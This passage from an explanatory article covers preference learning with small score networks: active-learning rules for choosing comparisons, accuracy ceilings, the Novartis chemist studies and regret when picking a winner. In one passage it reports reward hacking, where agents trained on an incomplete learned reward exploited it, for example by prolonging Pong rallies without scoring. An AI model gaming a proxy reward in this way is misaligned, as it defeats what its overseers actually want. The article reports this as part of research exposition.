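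This supports the general claim that clear answers help, but it doesn't test the margin condition directly. The researchers left the utilities unchanged and made the answers ambiguous, so many of the ambiguous pairs had large true margins. The experiment also reduced the amount of useful data. At 80 per cent, only about 3,300 comparisons still reflected the true preferences, and the published comparison doesn't show how a network trained on those alone would have performed.

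Luo and colleagues suggest that filtering out ambiguous answers may be necessary in practice. This makes sense when an answer is ambiguous because someone misread the listings or wasn't paying attention, but less so when the renter hesitates because two flats are about equally good, since the program then loses the same information as when it discards ties.

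## Choosing which pair to ask about next

Some random questions have answers that are easy to guess, such as whether the renter prefers the best flat on the list to a damp basement. *Active learning* uses the answers so far to choose better questions. The program repeats four steps:

1. Train the network on all the answers so far, beginning with a few dozen about random pairs.
2. Rate every pair the renter hasn't compared by how much its answer would teach.
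3. Ask the renter about the highest-rated pair, or about a batch of highly rated pairs.
4. Add the answers to the training data and return to step 1.

The formula in step 2 is the *selection rule*. Retraining is quick enough for the program to repeat the loop after every few answers.

### What one answer teaches

Let x be the difference between the feature vectors of flats A and B, and p the probability that the renter picks A. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, the gradient of the pairwise loss with respect to the weights is −(1 − p)·x when the renter picks A and p·x when the renter picks B. The *Fisher information* of the comparison is the average of this gradient's outer product with itself:

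p·(1 − p)²·xxᵀ + (1 − p)·p²·xxᵀ = p(1 − p)·xxᵀ.

Here xxᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of x. The total information is the sum of the information from each answer, and with many answers its inverse is roughly the covariance matrix of the errors in the weights.

A network's score is a weighted sum of the outputs of its last hidden layer, not of its inputs. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) therefore applies the formula to that layer and treats the earlier layers as fixed.

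The factor p(1 − p) is largest when both answers are equally likely, while xxᵀ grows with the square of the difference between the flats. With a single feature, a larger difference increases xxᵀ but also makes the answer more predictable, which lowers p(1 − p). If the true weight is 1 and the flats differ by t, the information from one answer is t²p(1 − p). The last column shows roughly how many such answers it takes to estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.2.

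| Difference t | Better flat wins | Information | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 430 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 130 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 57 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 150 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.021 | 1,200 |

The information peaks near t = 2.4, where the answer is about 92 per cent predictable. A near-tie gives little information because the answer is close to a coin flip whatever the weight is. At t = 0.1, doubling the weight raises the preference probability only from 52 to 55 per cent. But at t = 2.4, doubling it raises the probability from 92 to 99 per cent, so upsets, where the option with lower utility is chosen, become about ten times rarer. With much larger differences, upsets are too rare for their frequency to be measured.

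Random pairs do fairly well by this measure. If the feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, random pairs average 0.20, a little under half the maximum. Even a perfect selection rule would therefore cut the number of answers needed by only about half.

### Near-ties that are worth asking about

A popular rule, *uncertainty sampling*, picks the pair whose predicted preference probability is closest to 50 per cent. Once there are two features, this rule no longer conflicts with the table or with Luo and colleagues' advice to filter out ambiguous answers, because two flats can then be equally good and still very different.

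Suppose the renter cares equally about quiet and low rent, with a true weight of 1 on each. The next table separates information about the trade-off (the difference between the two weights) from information about the weights' overall size.

| Pair | Difference in quiet, cheapness | Probability | Trade-off | Overall size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-twins | 0.1, −0.1 | 50% | 0.005 | 0 |
| Quiet against cheap | 2, −2 | 50% | 2 | 0 |
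| Better on both | 1.2, 1.2 | 92% | 0 | 0.22 |

The first two pairs are both exact ties, but an answer to the second gives 400 times as much information about the trade-off. If the true weights were 1.5 on quiet and 0.5 on cheapness, the renter would pick the quiet flat in the second pair 88 per cent of the time. Several answers split between the two flats therefore suggest that the renter values quiet and cheapness about equally. In the first pair, where the flats are nearly identical, the same change in the weights would raise the probability of picking the quieter flat only from 50 to 52 per cent.

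The pair in which one flat is better on both features measures only the overall size of the weights, which affects the preference probabilities but not the order of the flats. A renter who wants a good ranking should therefore compare flats that are close in value but differ in their features. This isn't apparent with a single feature, because the order then depends only on the sign of the weight, and anything else learned is about the scale.

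In a score table, every pair has a difference vector of the same length, with a 1 for one flat and a −1 for the other. Near-ties are therefore the most informative pairs, if we ignore what earlier answers have covered. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated this case in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*. At low and moderate noise, they recovered the ranking best by picking the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes. At the highest noise levels, they got better rankings by picking the comparison expected to spread the scores furthest apart relative to their uncertainty.

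### Disagreement and information gain

A predicted probability of 50 per cent can mean that two flats are equally good or that the network has seen too few relevant answers. Another answer will help much only in the second case. Training an *ensemble* of networks from different random starts, as for flats with no comparisons, distinguishes the two cases.

The *disagreement* rule picks the pair for which the predictions p₁, …, p_M of the M networks have the highest variance. Christiano and colleagues chose video clips this way. *Expected information gain*, also called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), uses entropy instead:

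gain = H(average of the p_m) − average of the H(p_m), where H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is overall. The second measures how unpredictable it would remain if we knew which network was right. Their difference equals the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights. With two networks, it works out as follows:

| Predictions | Variance | Information gain, in bits |
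|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.59 and 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Uncertainty sampling would score the first two pairs equally, although the answer to the first would not help determine which network is right. The disagreement rule scores the last two pairs equally. Information gain is higher for the last pair because the second network assigns a probability of only 1 per cent to the unexpected answer, so getting that answer would almost rule out the network.

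Both rules require training several networks in every round. Rating the pairs takes little computation, because each network scores just the 40 flats and subtracting those scores gives all 780 margins. A more serious problem is that the rules rate each pair separately. If the networks give a houseboat very different scores, all 39 pairs that include it may get high ratings, and a batch of ten could contain nothing else. Networks with the same design and training data can also make the same mistake, and then neither rule will detect it.

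### D-optimal design

*D-optimal design* comes from the classical theory of experiments and needs only one network. It picks the batch with the largest value of

determinant of [sum over the batch of p(1 − p)·xxᵀ],

where x is now the difference in the outputs of the last hidden layer and p is the network's own prediction. The larger the determinant, the smaller the region of weights that remains plausible. Shen and colleagues also test a version that includes the information from past answers.

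In that version, adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)·v, where v is the current variance of the pair's margin. The rule therefore favours pairs with an uncertain margin and an unpredictable answer. It also discourages repeating a question. For example, if p is 0.5 and v is 4, the first answer doubles the determinant and cuts v to 2, so asking again would multiply the determinant by only 1.5. An unrelated pair with a margin variance of 3 and the same p would multiply it by 1.75, so it should come next.

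There are about 2 × 10³⁹ possible batches of 20 pairs, too many to search. Shen and colleagues use a shortcut that starts with every pair included and rates each one by how fast the determinant falls as that pair's weight decreases. Two copies of the same pair get the same rating, so the shortcut can select both. For a network with 16 units in its last hidden layer, the matrix is only 16 by 16, so the renter's program can build the batch one pair at a time, updating the matrix after each choice.

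With fewer than 16 comparisons, the determinant of that matrix is zero. Adding a small constant to the diagonal solves this and amounts to a prior belief about the weights. A more serious problem is that the rule ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers. If none of the hidden units responds to street noise yet, a pair that differs only in noise has x = 0 and appears uninformative.

### The test of eight rules

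Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, including random choice, on responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The predictor was a multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers and embeddings as input. Each round began with 500 prompts, which gave 22,500 possible pairs of responses to the same prompt. The program selected a batch of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 pairs from 20,000 of these. Other reward models, rather than people, labeled the selected pairs.

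Both versions of D-optimal design ranked responses better than the other methods and picked better responses from lists of 500. Their results also varied less between runs, and they worked best with small batches. Shen and colleagues present the gains as learning curves, not as a percentage reduction in the number of answers needed.

Letting the program pair responses to different prompts improved every method, especially uncertainty sampling. This setup is closer to the renter's, where any flat can be compared with any other. In a separate example with two features and 16 hidden units, D-optimal design often paired one item with many others. This resembles the star design that did well in simulations by Shah and colleagues.

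### Small networks on a frozen model

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reduced the computation needed for an ensemble by training several small multilayer perceptrons on top of one frozen language model. They used the average of the perceptrons' outputs as the score and the standard deviation as a measure of its uncertainty. For each prompt, their program chose two responses from a pool written by 30 language models, and another language model judged which was better. They then trained a separate reward model on the chosen pairs.

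Two rules are designed to find pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible probability of being preferred to the other, given the uncertainty in both scores. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* draws two sets of plausible scores, then pairs the best response under one set with the worst under the other.

The reward model started with an accuracy score of 0.290 on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

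| Selection rule | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.312 |
| Most uncertain preference probability (InfoMax) | 0.297 |
| Random pairs | 0.278 |
| Two plausible best responses (MaxMinLCB) | 0.230 |
| Two plausible best responses (double Thompson sampling) | 0.224 |

Random pairs clearly beat the two rules that concentrate on the best responses, and did about as well as picking the most uncertain pair. Melikidze and colleagues explain that comparing two strong responses gives a weak training signal, and they suggest that variety matters more for reward models than large differences in quality. The two rules did find high-quality responses, as intended, so their poor results matter less if the renter only wants the best flat and doesn't need accurate scores for the rest.

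The paper's main result, equal or better performance with one-sixth of the data, applies to fine-tuning language models directly. Reward models needed 40,000 selected comparisons to match training on the full dataset of about 60,000, which is about a third fewer.

### One network instead of an ensemble

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) replaces the ensemble with a single network and a probability distribution over its weights. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and more than 4,000 weights, so a full covariance matrix would have at least 16 million entries. Zhou and Biyik restricted the uncertainty to 200 directions in the space of weights, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries.

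To find these directions, the program trains the network on eight answers and saves its weights at 200 points during training. A *singular value decomposition* extracts the directions in which the weights moved most. After each new answer, an *extended Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, updates the mean and covariance. The update is large when the weights are uncertain and the answer is surprising. The program can then draw 100 plausible networks from the distribution and calculate the information gain without training each one separately.

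Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated robot tasks, with 60 questions per task and simulated answers that were wrong roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the time. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. The next table shows how much the information gain rule improved on choosing pairs at random, for each way of representing uncertainty. Performance is measured by the normalised area under the learning curve for predicting held-out answers.

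| How the method represents uncertainty | Gain over random pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Gaussian around the trained weights (Laplace) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Samples of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| 200-direction subspace | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Randomly switched-off units (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing which pairs to ask about helped the ensemble most, while the subspace method gained almost nothing. When both methods chose their pairs, the subspace method still beat the ensemble by 0.05. The subspace method with random pairs therefore beat the ensemble with selected pairs by about 0.04, so the learning method mattered more here than the choice of pairs.

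The renter's network of 161 weights and constants is small enough for a full covariance matrix, so it doesn't need the subspace. The assumed noise levels would still have to be set carefully, because Zhou and Biyik found that the filter's performance depended heavily on them.

### Stopping when the winner is clear

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise D-optimal design and the related *G-optimal design*, which reduces the largest uncertainty in any margin. If a margin is 3 ± 2, the winner is already clear, however wide the interval. A margin of 0.2 ± 0.8 has a narrower interval, but the winner is unknown. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

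half-width of the interval − |estimated margin|.

This gives −1 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, so the program asks about the second.

They illustrate the saving with d pairs, each depending on a different feature. One pair has margin ε and the rest have margin 1. A rule that always picks the widest interval needs on the order of d/ε² answers to determine every winner, because it keeps asking about all the pairs until the hardest one is settled. The new rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For eight pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 800 answers versus 108, ignoring constants and logarithms.

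Zhao and Jun also give a more complicated algorithm with an *instance-dependent* guarantee, meaning that the number of answers depends on the actual margins and features instead of the worst possible case. The main term is the smallest achievable value, over all ways of dividing the questions among the pairs, of

the largest variance / margin² of any pair.

The paper proves that no method can improve on this term by more than a constant factor if the margins are bounded. However, the confidence bound holds only if earlier answers didn't influence the choice of pairs, so the algorithm has to ask all its selected questions again at the end, which would be a lot of extra work for the renter.

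The goal of finding the winner of every pair is also stricter than the renter's. It uses most of the questions on near-ties, even between two bad flats. The renter can limit the rule to pairs that include a flat that might be the best, and stop once the plausible loss from choosing the wrong flat is small.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on recorded human choices between chatbot responses, scoring each response with a weighted sum of its frozen embedding features. The rule selected 50 comparisons at a time, and results were averaged over 50 runs. Models trained on its selections predicted held-out choices more accurately than models trained on random pairs or on pairs chosen by four other rules. D-optimal design did well early but then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. As in the test of eight rules, the gains are shown as curves, with no figure for how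 many fewer answers the rule needs.

### Building the ideal pair

Instead of searching a list of pairs, a program can work out what the most informative pair would look like. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, follow Jamieson and Nowak in assuming that the person prefers candidates closer to an ideal point w. They also assume that people answer unreliably when two candidates are almost identical or have nothing in common. The probability of choosing candidate a over candidate b is

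F((D_b − D_a) / (σ₀·√(D_a² + D_b²))),

where D_a and D_b are the squared distances from w, σ₀ sets the noise level, and F is a symmetric noise distribution such as the logistic function. The noise grows as the candidates move away from the ideal point.

The candidates in the best pair lie on opposite sides of the current estimate of w, along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain. They should be neither too close together nor too far apart. Suppose the true ideal point is one unit from the estimate and σ₀ is 0.5. With logistic noise, placing the candidates 0.1 units on either side of the estimate gives a 63 per cent chance of the correct answer. At 1 unit the chance is 88 per cent, but at 10 units it falls to 63 per cent. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the answer would keep getting more reliable as the candidates moved further apart.

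This approach suits machine settings, which the program can adjust freely, but the renter can't order a flat with chosen features. For fixed lists, Nadagouda and colleagues first filter the real pairs by how close they come to the ideal pair, then calculate the information gain only for those that remain. With 780 pairs, the renter's program can skip the filter and calculate the gain for all of them.

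The ideal pairs beat random ones on artificial data and in tuning the controller of a simulated robot. On one user's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, the filtered search predicted choices about as well as an exhaustive search and took much less time. The comparisons with random pairs are again published as curves. The assumption about dissimilar candidates seems reasonable for flats, since a studio by the station and a six-room flat on the outskirts may be hard to compare.

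### When random pairs do as well

A selection rule chooses questions using the model being trained, so a poor early model leads to poor questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied robots that start with a belief about a person's preferences based on imperfect demonstrations. With standard active learning, a robot uses its first questions to correct errors in that belief. Their method keeps the belief about features the person taught well, discards it for features the person neglected, and assumes irrelevant features have weights near zero.

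In simulations, this performed up to 30.8 per cent better than standard active learning when there were few questions. It also helped in a study with people, as did telling them which features to focus on. A renter reusing a network from an earlier search could do the same. After changing jobs, for example, the renter could discard what the network had learned about commuting. If the program tells the renter to focus on noise, it should treat the answer as evidence only about noise.

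Near-duplicate pairs can waste questions even when the program asks one question at a time. Zhao and Jun created 100 artificial pairs, 40 of which had small margins and differed in almost the same direction. Uncertainty sampling kept picking from those 40, so the model learned little about the other directions. It did much worse than random choice, which covers all directions by chance.

A wrong noise model also distorts the ratings. Suppose the renter answers one question in ten at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. In the single-feature case, the most information a question can give falls from 0.44 to 0.27, and the difference that gives the most information falls from 2.4 to about 2. At a difference of 5, the information falls from 0.17 to 0.02, so a rule based on the ordinary Bradley–Terry model overrates that pair about tenfold. Random answers don't always do so much damage.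 At moderate noise, Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of the outcomes with coin flips and got nearly the same ranking.

Real answers may depart from the model in several ways at once. When Zhou and Biyik replaced their simulated answers with choices from crowdworkers, none of the five methods did better with selected pairs than with random ones, and none predicted the choices well. They think this was probably because the workers had different preferences. Learning from a single renter avoids that problem, but the experiment can't show whether active selection would have helped with any one worker.

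Selected pairs are also unsuitable for measuring accuracy. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a warning by the assessment researcher Tom Bramley that adaptive pairing artificially inflates reliability scores in educational testing. For the renter, selected pairs could instead make the network look worse than it is on ordinary pairs, because the validation set would be full of difficult trade-offs. Cross-validation on the selected answers doesn't fix this, so the renter needs a separate set of random comparisons. With 300 answers, the renter could use 60 random ones for validation, 40 random ones to start the network and 200 in batches of five. Making one pair in each batch random would protect against a selection rule that keeps skipping part of the list. Jayasinghe and colleagues rely on occasional random questions like these to prove that their scores converge.

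## Testing the predictor on human judgments and picking a winner

Pair accuracy on held-out comparisons is the simplest measure of how well the scores predict new answers. It counts a prediction as wrong for disagreeing with the renter, even if the renter made a mistake, and it counts a narrow miss as much as a bad one.

The *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC) takes the size of the margins into account. To compute it, we list every held-out pair in both orders and split the list into wins and losses for the first flat. The AUROC is the chance that the predicted margin for the first flat is higher in a random win than in a random loss. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

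For example, suppose the winner's score was higher by 2, higher by 1 and lower by 0.5 in three comparisons. Pair accuracy is 67 per cent. Subtracting the loser's score from the winner's gives margins of 2, 1 and −0.5, and subtracting in the opposite order gives −2, −1 and 0.5. The margin from the first set is higher in eight of the nine possible pairings between the sets, so the AUROC is 0.89. The two measures therefore can't be compared directly. If the predicted margins in favour of the winners follow a normal distribution, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a pair accuracy of only 68 per cent.

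*Rank correlation* compares the order of the scores with a complete true ranking. Kendall's version equals 2 × (pair accuracy) − 1 if there are no ties, and Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Researchers use these measures mostly in simulations because few people can rank a long list reliably.

Regret matters most to the renter, and the other measures can fail to reflect it. If the scores put the worst of 40 flats first and rank the other 39 correctly, the renter moves into the worst flat, but pair accuracy is still 95 per cent because only 39 of the 780 pairs are in the wrong order.

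### The human ceiling

No predictor can match all of a person's answers if the person sometimes answers the same question differently. Suppose the renter gives the same answer twice 80 per cent of the time. If every pair is equally difficult, a perfect predictor would have a pair accuracy of 89 per cent, the rate at which single answers match the renter's settled preference. If the renter is instead certain about 60 per cent of the pairs and answers the rest at random, the agreement is still 80 per cent, but a perfect predictor would get only 80 per cent right. Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs with 80 per cent agreement gives a maximum accuracy between these two.

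The same calculation works for a single set of scores shared by several people if you replace agreement between one person's answers with agreement between people, though the ceiling is usually lower. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in which 19 chemists selected promising starting points for drugs from about 4,000 small molecules, and a separate classifier was trained on each chemist's selections. One type of classifier reached an AUROC above 0.7 for 15 of the 19, so most chemists were fairly consistent. But they agreed little with one another, and mostly about which molecules were bad.

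Most of the chemists seemed to rely on only one or two kinds of property, such as size or the arrangement of rings. They often didn't know which ones they relied on, and they overestimated how many they used. If renters are similar, a few good features may be enough, and their choices are a better guide to their preferences than their explanations.

### Thirty-five chemists at Novartis

Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, trained a score network on the choices of 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. The researchers showed the chemists two molecules at a time and asked which one they would follow up early in the search for a drug. They kept the question vague on purpose so that the chemists would answer quickly and from intuition.

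The researchers measured agreement in two preliminary rounds. Each participant judged 200 pairs and then 20 of them again, in a random order and position. After the first round, chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs in which both molecules had obvious faults, so they filtered out such molecules.

The study reports agreement as *kappa* (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Left and right won about equally often, so two answers agree (1 + κ)/2 of the time. The ceiling on pair accuracy then lies between (1 + κ)/2 and (1 + √κ)/2.

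| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 9 | 14 |
| Kappa, same chemist twice | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Ceiling for one chemist's scores | 80–89% | 80–88% |
| Kappa, different chemists | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Ceiling for shared scores | 70–82% | 66–78% |

Choung and colleagues also report how often each chemist gave the same answer to a repeated pair. The average is about 90 per cent, which is too high for kappas of 0.6. The figures would fit if the researchers divided the number of disagreements by the number of answers, which is twice the number of repeated pairs, when they should have divided by the number of pairs. The true rate is therefore probably about 80 per cent, close to the rate for risky choices.

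In the main study, the chemists gave just over 5,000 answers in several months, about 140 per chemist. The molecules came from a pool of 1.8 million. No pair appeared twice, and the researchers treated all the chemists as a single judge. After every 1,000 answers, the researchers retrained the network and chose new pairs whose predicted margins were most uncertain. They measured this uncertainty by making 100 predictions with random hidden units switched off. Each batch included at most one comparison between any two groups of similar molecules.

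The network was an ordinary multilayer perceptron that scored both molecules with the same weights. Its inputs were 2,048 counts of chemical substructures and a set of standard chemical properties. In cross-validation, the AUROC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 answers to just over 0.74 with 5,000 and was still rising. On the preliminary pairs, which the researchers never used for training, the AUROC levelled off at about 0.75 after three batches.

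If the margins are normally distributed, those cross-validation figures correspond to pair accuracies of about 57 and 68 per cent. The pool of molecules was so large that most held-out pairs probably contained molecules the network had never seen, so this was close to a test on new candidates. The 68 per cent figure is within the range of possible ceilings for shared scores, so the chemists' disagreements may explain many of the remaining errors. The 57 per cent figure is a reason not to expect much from few answers when the candidates are varied and the judges disagree. The renter's task is easier because it involves one judge and 40 flats.

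### What the chemists' scores added

Choung and colleagues compared the scores with properties that chemistry software already calculates. No correlation exceeded 0.4, and the strongest was with QED, a standard formula for how much a molecule resembles a drug. Random scores would also correlate weakly with these properties, but they couldn't predict held-out answers. The weak correlations and the successful predictions together suggest that the network learned something that no single standard property measures.

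The researchers also tested whether the scores could separate approved drugs and other molecules of medical interest from molecules that a computer had generated by systematically combining atoms. The scores did this well and QED did it poorly, but part of this apparent advantage came from size, because the real drugs were much larger than the generated molecules. When the researchers compared only small molecules, QED worked well too, while the network's scores were close to useless for the smallest approved drugs.

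The researchers also tested the network more directly by examining molecules that had passed Novartis's rules for rejecting bad structures but that the network scored poorly. They judged some to be too complex, or too flexible with too many different features, which are faults that are hard to write as rules. But they show only four examples, and they were judging their own model. Novartis now uses the scores to filter long lists of molecules without manual inspection.

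Nahal, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery*, object that a network like this is a black box. They fitted a weighted sum of ten known properties to each of three chemists' likes and dislikes of 150 molecules. The weights mostly matched the chemists' own accounts. For example, one had looked for suspicious structures and another for molecules that were easy to make. This supports separate scores for each person, but the three chemists were co-authors, and without a held-out test the study can't show whether the simpler model predicts as well.

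### Language models on the same comparisons

Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, tested leading large language models from 2024 on 1,000 of the Novartis comparisons, without training them on the chemists' choices. Each molecule was written as text. The models' choices were often no better than random guessing, even though the best model scored almost twice as high as the best human expert on the study's chemistry questions.

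The Novartis network was trained on thousands of answers by the same chemists, while the language models were given only the question, so the test doesn't show that small networks are better at chemistry. The language models may have lacked information about these chemists' preferences more than knowledge about molecules. They are also two years old, and much stronger models are now available. A more useful test would give a current model a few hundred of the chemists' answers as examples.

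### Simulated robots and video games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built the best-known small predictor trained by people, which they used to teach simulated robots. It had two hidden layers of 64 units and scored each moment of a robot's movement. A clip's score was the sum of the scores of its moments. The predictor learned from comparisons of one- to two-second clips while the robot learned to move in ways that got high scores. Each task already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the robot and used only to measure its performance.

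With 700 human answers per task, the robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. Human answers ranged from half as useful to just as useful as error-free simulated ones, except on the task with a four-legged "ant", where they were clearly better. The instructions for that task told people to prefer an upright robot, which helped it learn. These results are less certain than they look, because each human result came from a single training run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the tasks.

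The method also taught behaviour for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give.

The results were weaker on seven Atari games, where the predictor needed about 5,500 human answers per game and a larger network to process images. The program learned a driving game better from human answers than from the true reward, because people rewarded progress towards overtaking a car even when the attempt failed. But it never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

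The failure most relevant to the renter came from a test with simulated answers. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the predictor learned only part of the true reward, and the program then pursued that part. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The early clips hadn't shown the situations that the program later sought out. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found similar problems, known as *reward hacking*, when they added human demonstrations and tested nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

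For language models, developers have mostly replaced such predictors with fine-tuned language models that output a score. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In mathematics and programming, a fixed rule can often supply the reward instead.

### Recent studies with people

Robotics researchers still use small predictors. *PAWS* (2026) presents a method for learning from preferences between segments of robot behaviour. Ten people each gave 50 answers on each of two simulated robot tasks, button pressing and door opening. On the door task, the version with a multilayer perceptron performed significantly better than every competing method. A version with a transformer, the more complex design behind language models, beat all but one of them.

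In *CRED* (2026), a study of how to choose questions for robots to ask, 25 people answered six questions per task. Their instructions implied a known reward function, so the researchers could measure how closely the learned function correlated with it. Because both studies told people what the robot was supposed to do, they test whether a program can recover a shared goal from human answers, which is easier to check than whether it has learned someone's taste.

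*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) is closer to the renter's problem. Twenty people compared the same 600 pairs of app designs, giving 12,000 answers about what they liked. They spent 2.5 to 4 hours each, or 15 to 24 seconds per answer. At that speed, the renter's 300 answers would take 75 minutes to two hours, compared with the 54 minutes estimated from the painting study.

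The best recent accuracy in predicting an individual's preferences is still 75.8 per cent, from the heart-transplant study, so a predictor trained on one person can realistically get 75 per cent of pairs right.

### What 75 per cent means for the winner

To estimate how good the top-scoring candidate is when pair accuracy is 75 per cent, we can assume that utilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We also assume that each score is the utility plus an independent error with the same distribution, so the errors vary as much as the utilities.

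We can plot each pair as a point, with the difference in utility, x, on the horizontal axis and the difference in errors, y, on the vertical axis. The points spread equally in all directions. The scores put a pair in the wrong order when x and the difference in scores, x + y, have opposite signs. This happens in two 45-degree wedges, which cover a quarter of the circle, so pair accuracy is 75 per cent. Accuracy against the person's answers would be slightly lower, at about 73 per cent if those answers match the true order 88 per cent of the time.

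Now take the top candidate from a list of 500. The largest of n standard normal draws has an expected value of

n · ∫ x · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ its distribution function. For n = 500, this is 3.04, which is the expected utility of the best candidate. Scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the highest score is √2 times as large, or about 4.3.

Utility and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winner's expected utility is therefore 4.3/2 = 2.15, which is still far above average. The expected regret is 3.04 − 2.15 = 0.89.

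| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's utility | Best candidate's utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 3.06 | 1.53 | 2.16 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 4.29 | 2.15 | 3.04 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.13 |

The overstatement in the winner's score grows with the length of the list because each extra candidate is another chance for a large positive error, and picking the highest score favours candidates with such errors. This happens even though the errors average zero over the whole list.

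Under the same assumptions, if the predictor orders a fraction *a* of pairs correctly, the winner it picks has an expected utility of sin(π(*a* − ½)) times the best candidate's. With 500 candidates, raising this accuracy from 75 to 90 per cent cuts the regret from 0.89 to 0.15.

### When a longer list makes the choice worse

In the table, a longer list still gives a better choice, because the winner's utility rises with its score. This depends on the errors being normally distributed. Suppose one candidate in 200, regardless of its utility, also gets 10 extra points by mistake, perhaps because it is a houseboat and the training data contained none. A list of 40 has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one such candidate, and a list of 500 has a 92 per cent chance. When there is one, it almost always wins. The winner's expected utility falls to about 1.3 for 40 candidates and 0.6 for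 500, so the longer list now gives the worse result. Pair accuracy would barely change, because so few candidates are affected.

Choung and colleagues ran into this problem when they used their scores to guide a program that invents molecules. Once the scores went above about 9 or below about -9, the limits of their data, the program produced odd and sometimes chemically invalid molecules. Stopping the search near those limits helped. A renter can likewise check any flat that scores well above all the flats in the comparisons before trusting its score.

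### Averaging several networks

Averaging the scores of an ensemble, once they are on a common scale, reduces the errors that differ from one network to the next.

Suppose half of the error variance in the 500-candidate example is common to all the networks and half is independent. Averaging ten networks leaves the common half at 0.5 and reduces the independent half to 0.05. Pair accuracy rises from 75 to 80 per cent, and the regret falls from 0.89 to 0.60. Adding more networks would hardly help, because averaging doesn't reduce the common half.

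Networks trained on the same answers share any error that comes from a missing feature or from the renter's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues gave each of their three networks a different random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement. This makes the networks less alike, but it can't add information that is missing from all the answers.

In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun and colleagues averaged ten predictors to select from 500 language-model responses. Averaging clearly improved results for both small neural networks and boosted trees, and generally helped the trees more. The benefit shrank when only about 5 per cent of the training answers were wrong. This is good evidence that averaging helps with long lists and noisy answers, although the judges were simulated.

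### Penalising uncertain scores

Correcting the overstatement can change the winner only if some scores are less certain than others. In the example, all 500 scores are equally uncertain, so halving them gives the right expected utilities and leaves their order unchanged.

With utilities distributed as before, a candidate with score s and error variance v has an expected utility of s/(1 + v). Flat A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, so its expected utility is 1.5. Flat B scores only 2.2, but its error variance is 0.25, so its expected utility is 1.76 and the renter should choose it.

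A common shortcut subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each score. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves A ahead, at 2 against 1.7, while subtracting two puts B ahead, at 1.2 against 1. The winner depends on the multiple, and choosing one well requires many held-out comparisons. The shortcut can also penalise uncertainty twice, because regularisation has usually already pulled uncertain scores towards the average.

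The evidence for such penalties is weaker than for averaging. Sun and colleagues attribute their gains to more conservative predictions, but they averaged the predictors and did not test a penalty. For the renter, a high but uncertain score is mainly a reason to look at the flat again.

### Putting the top few back to the person

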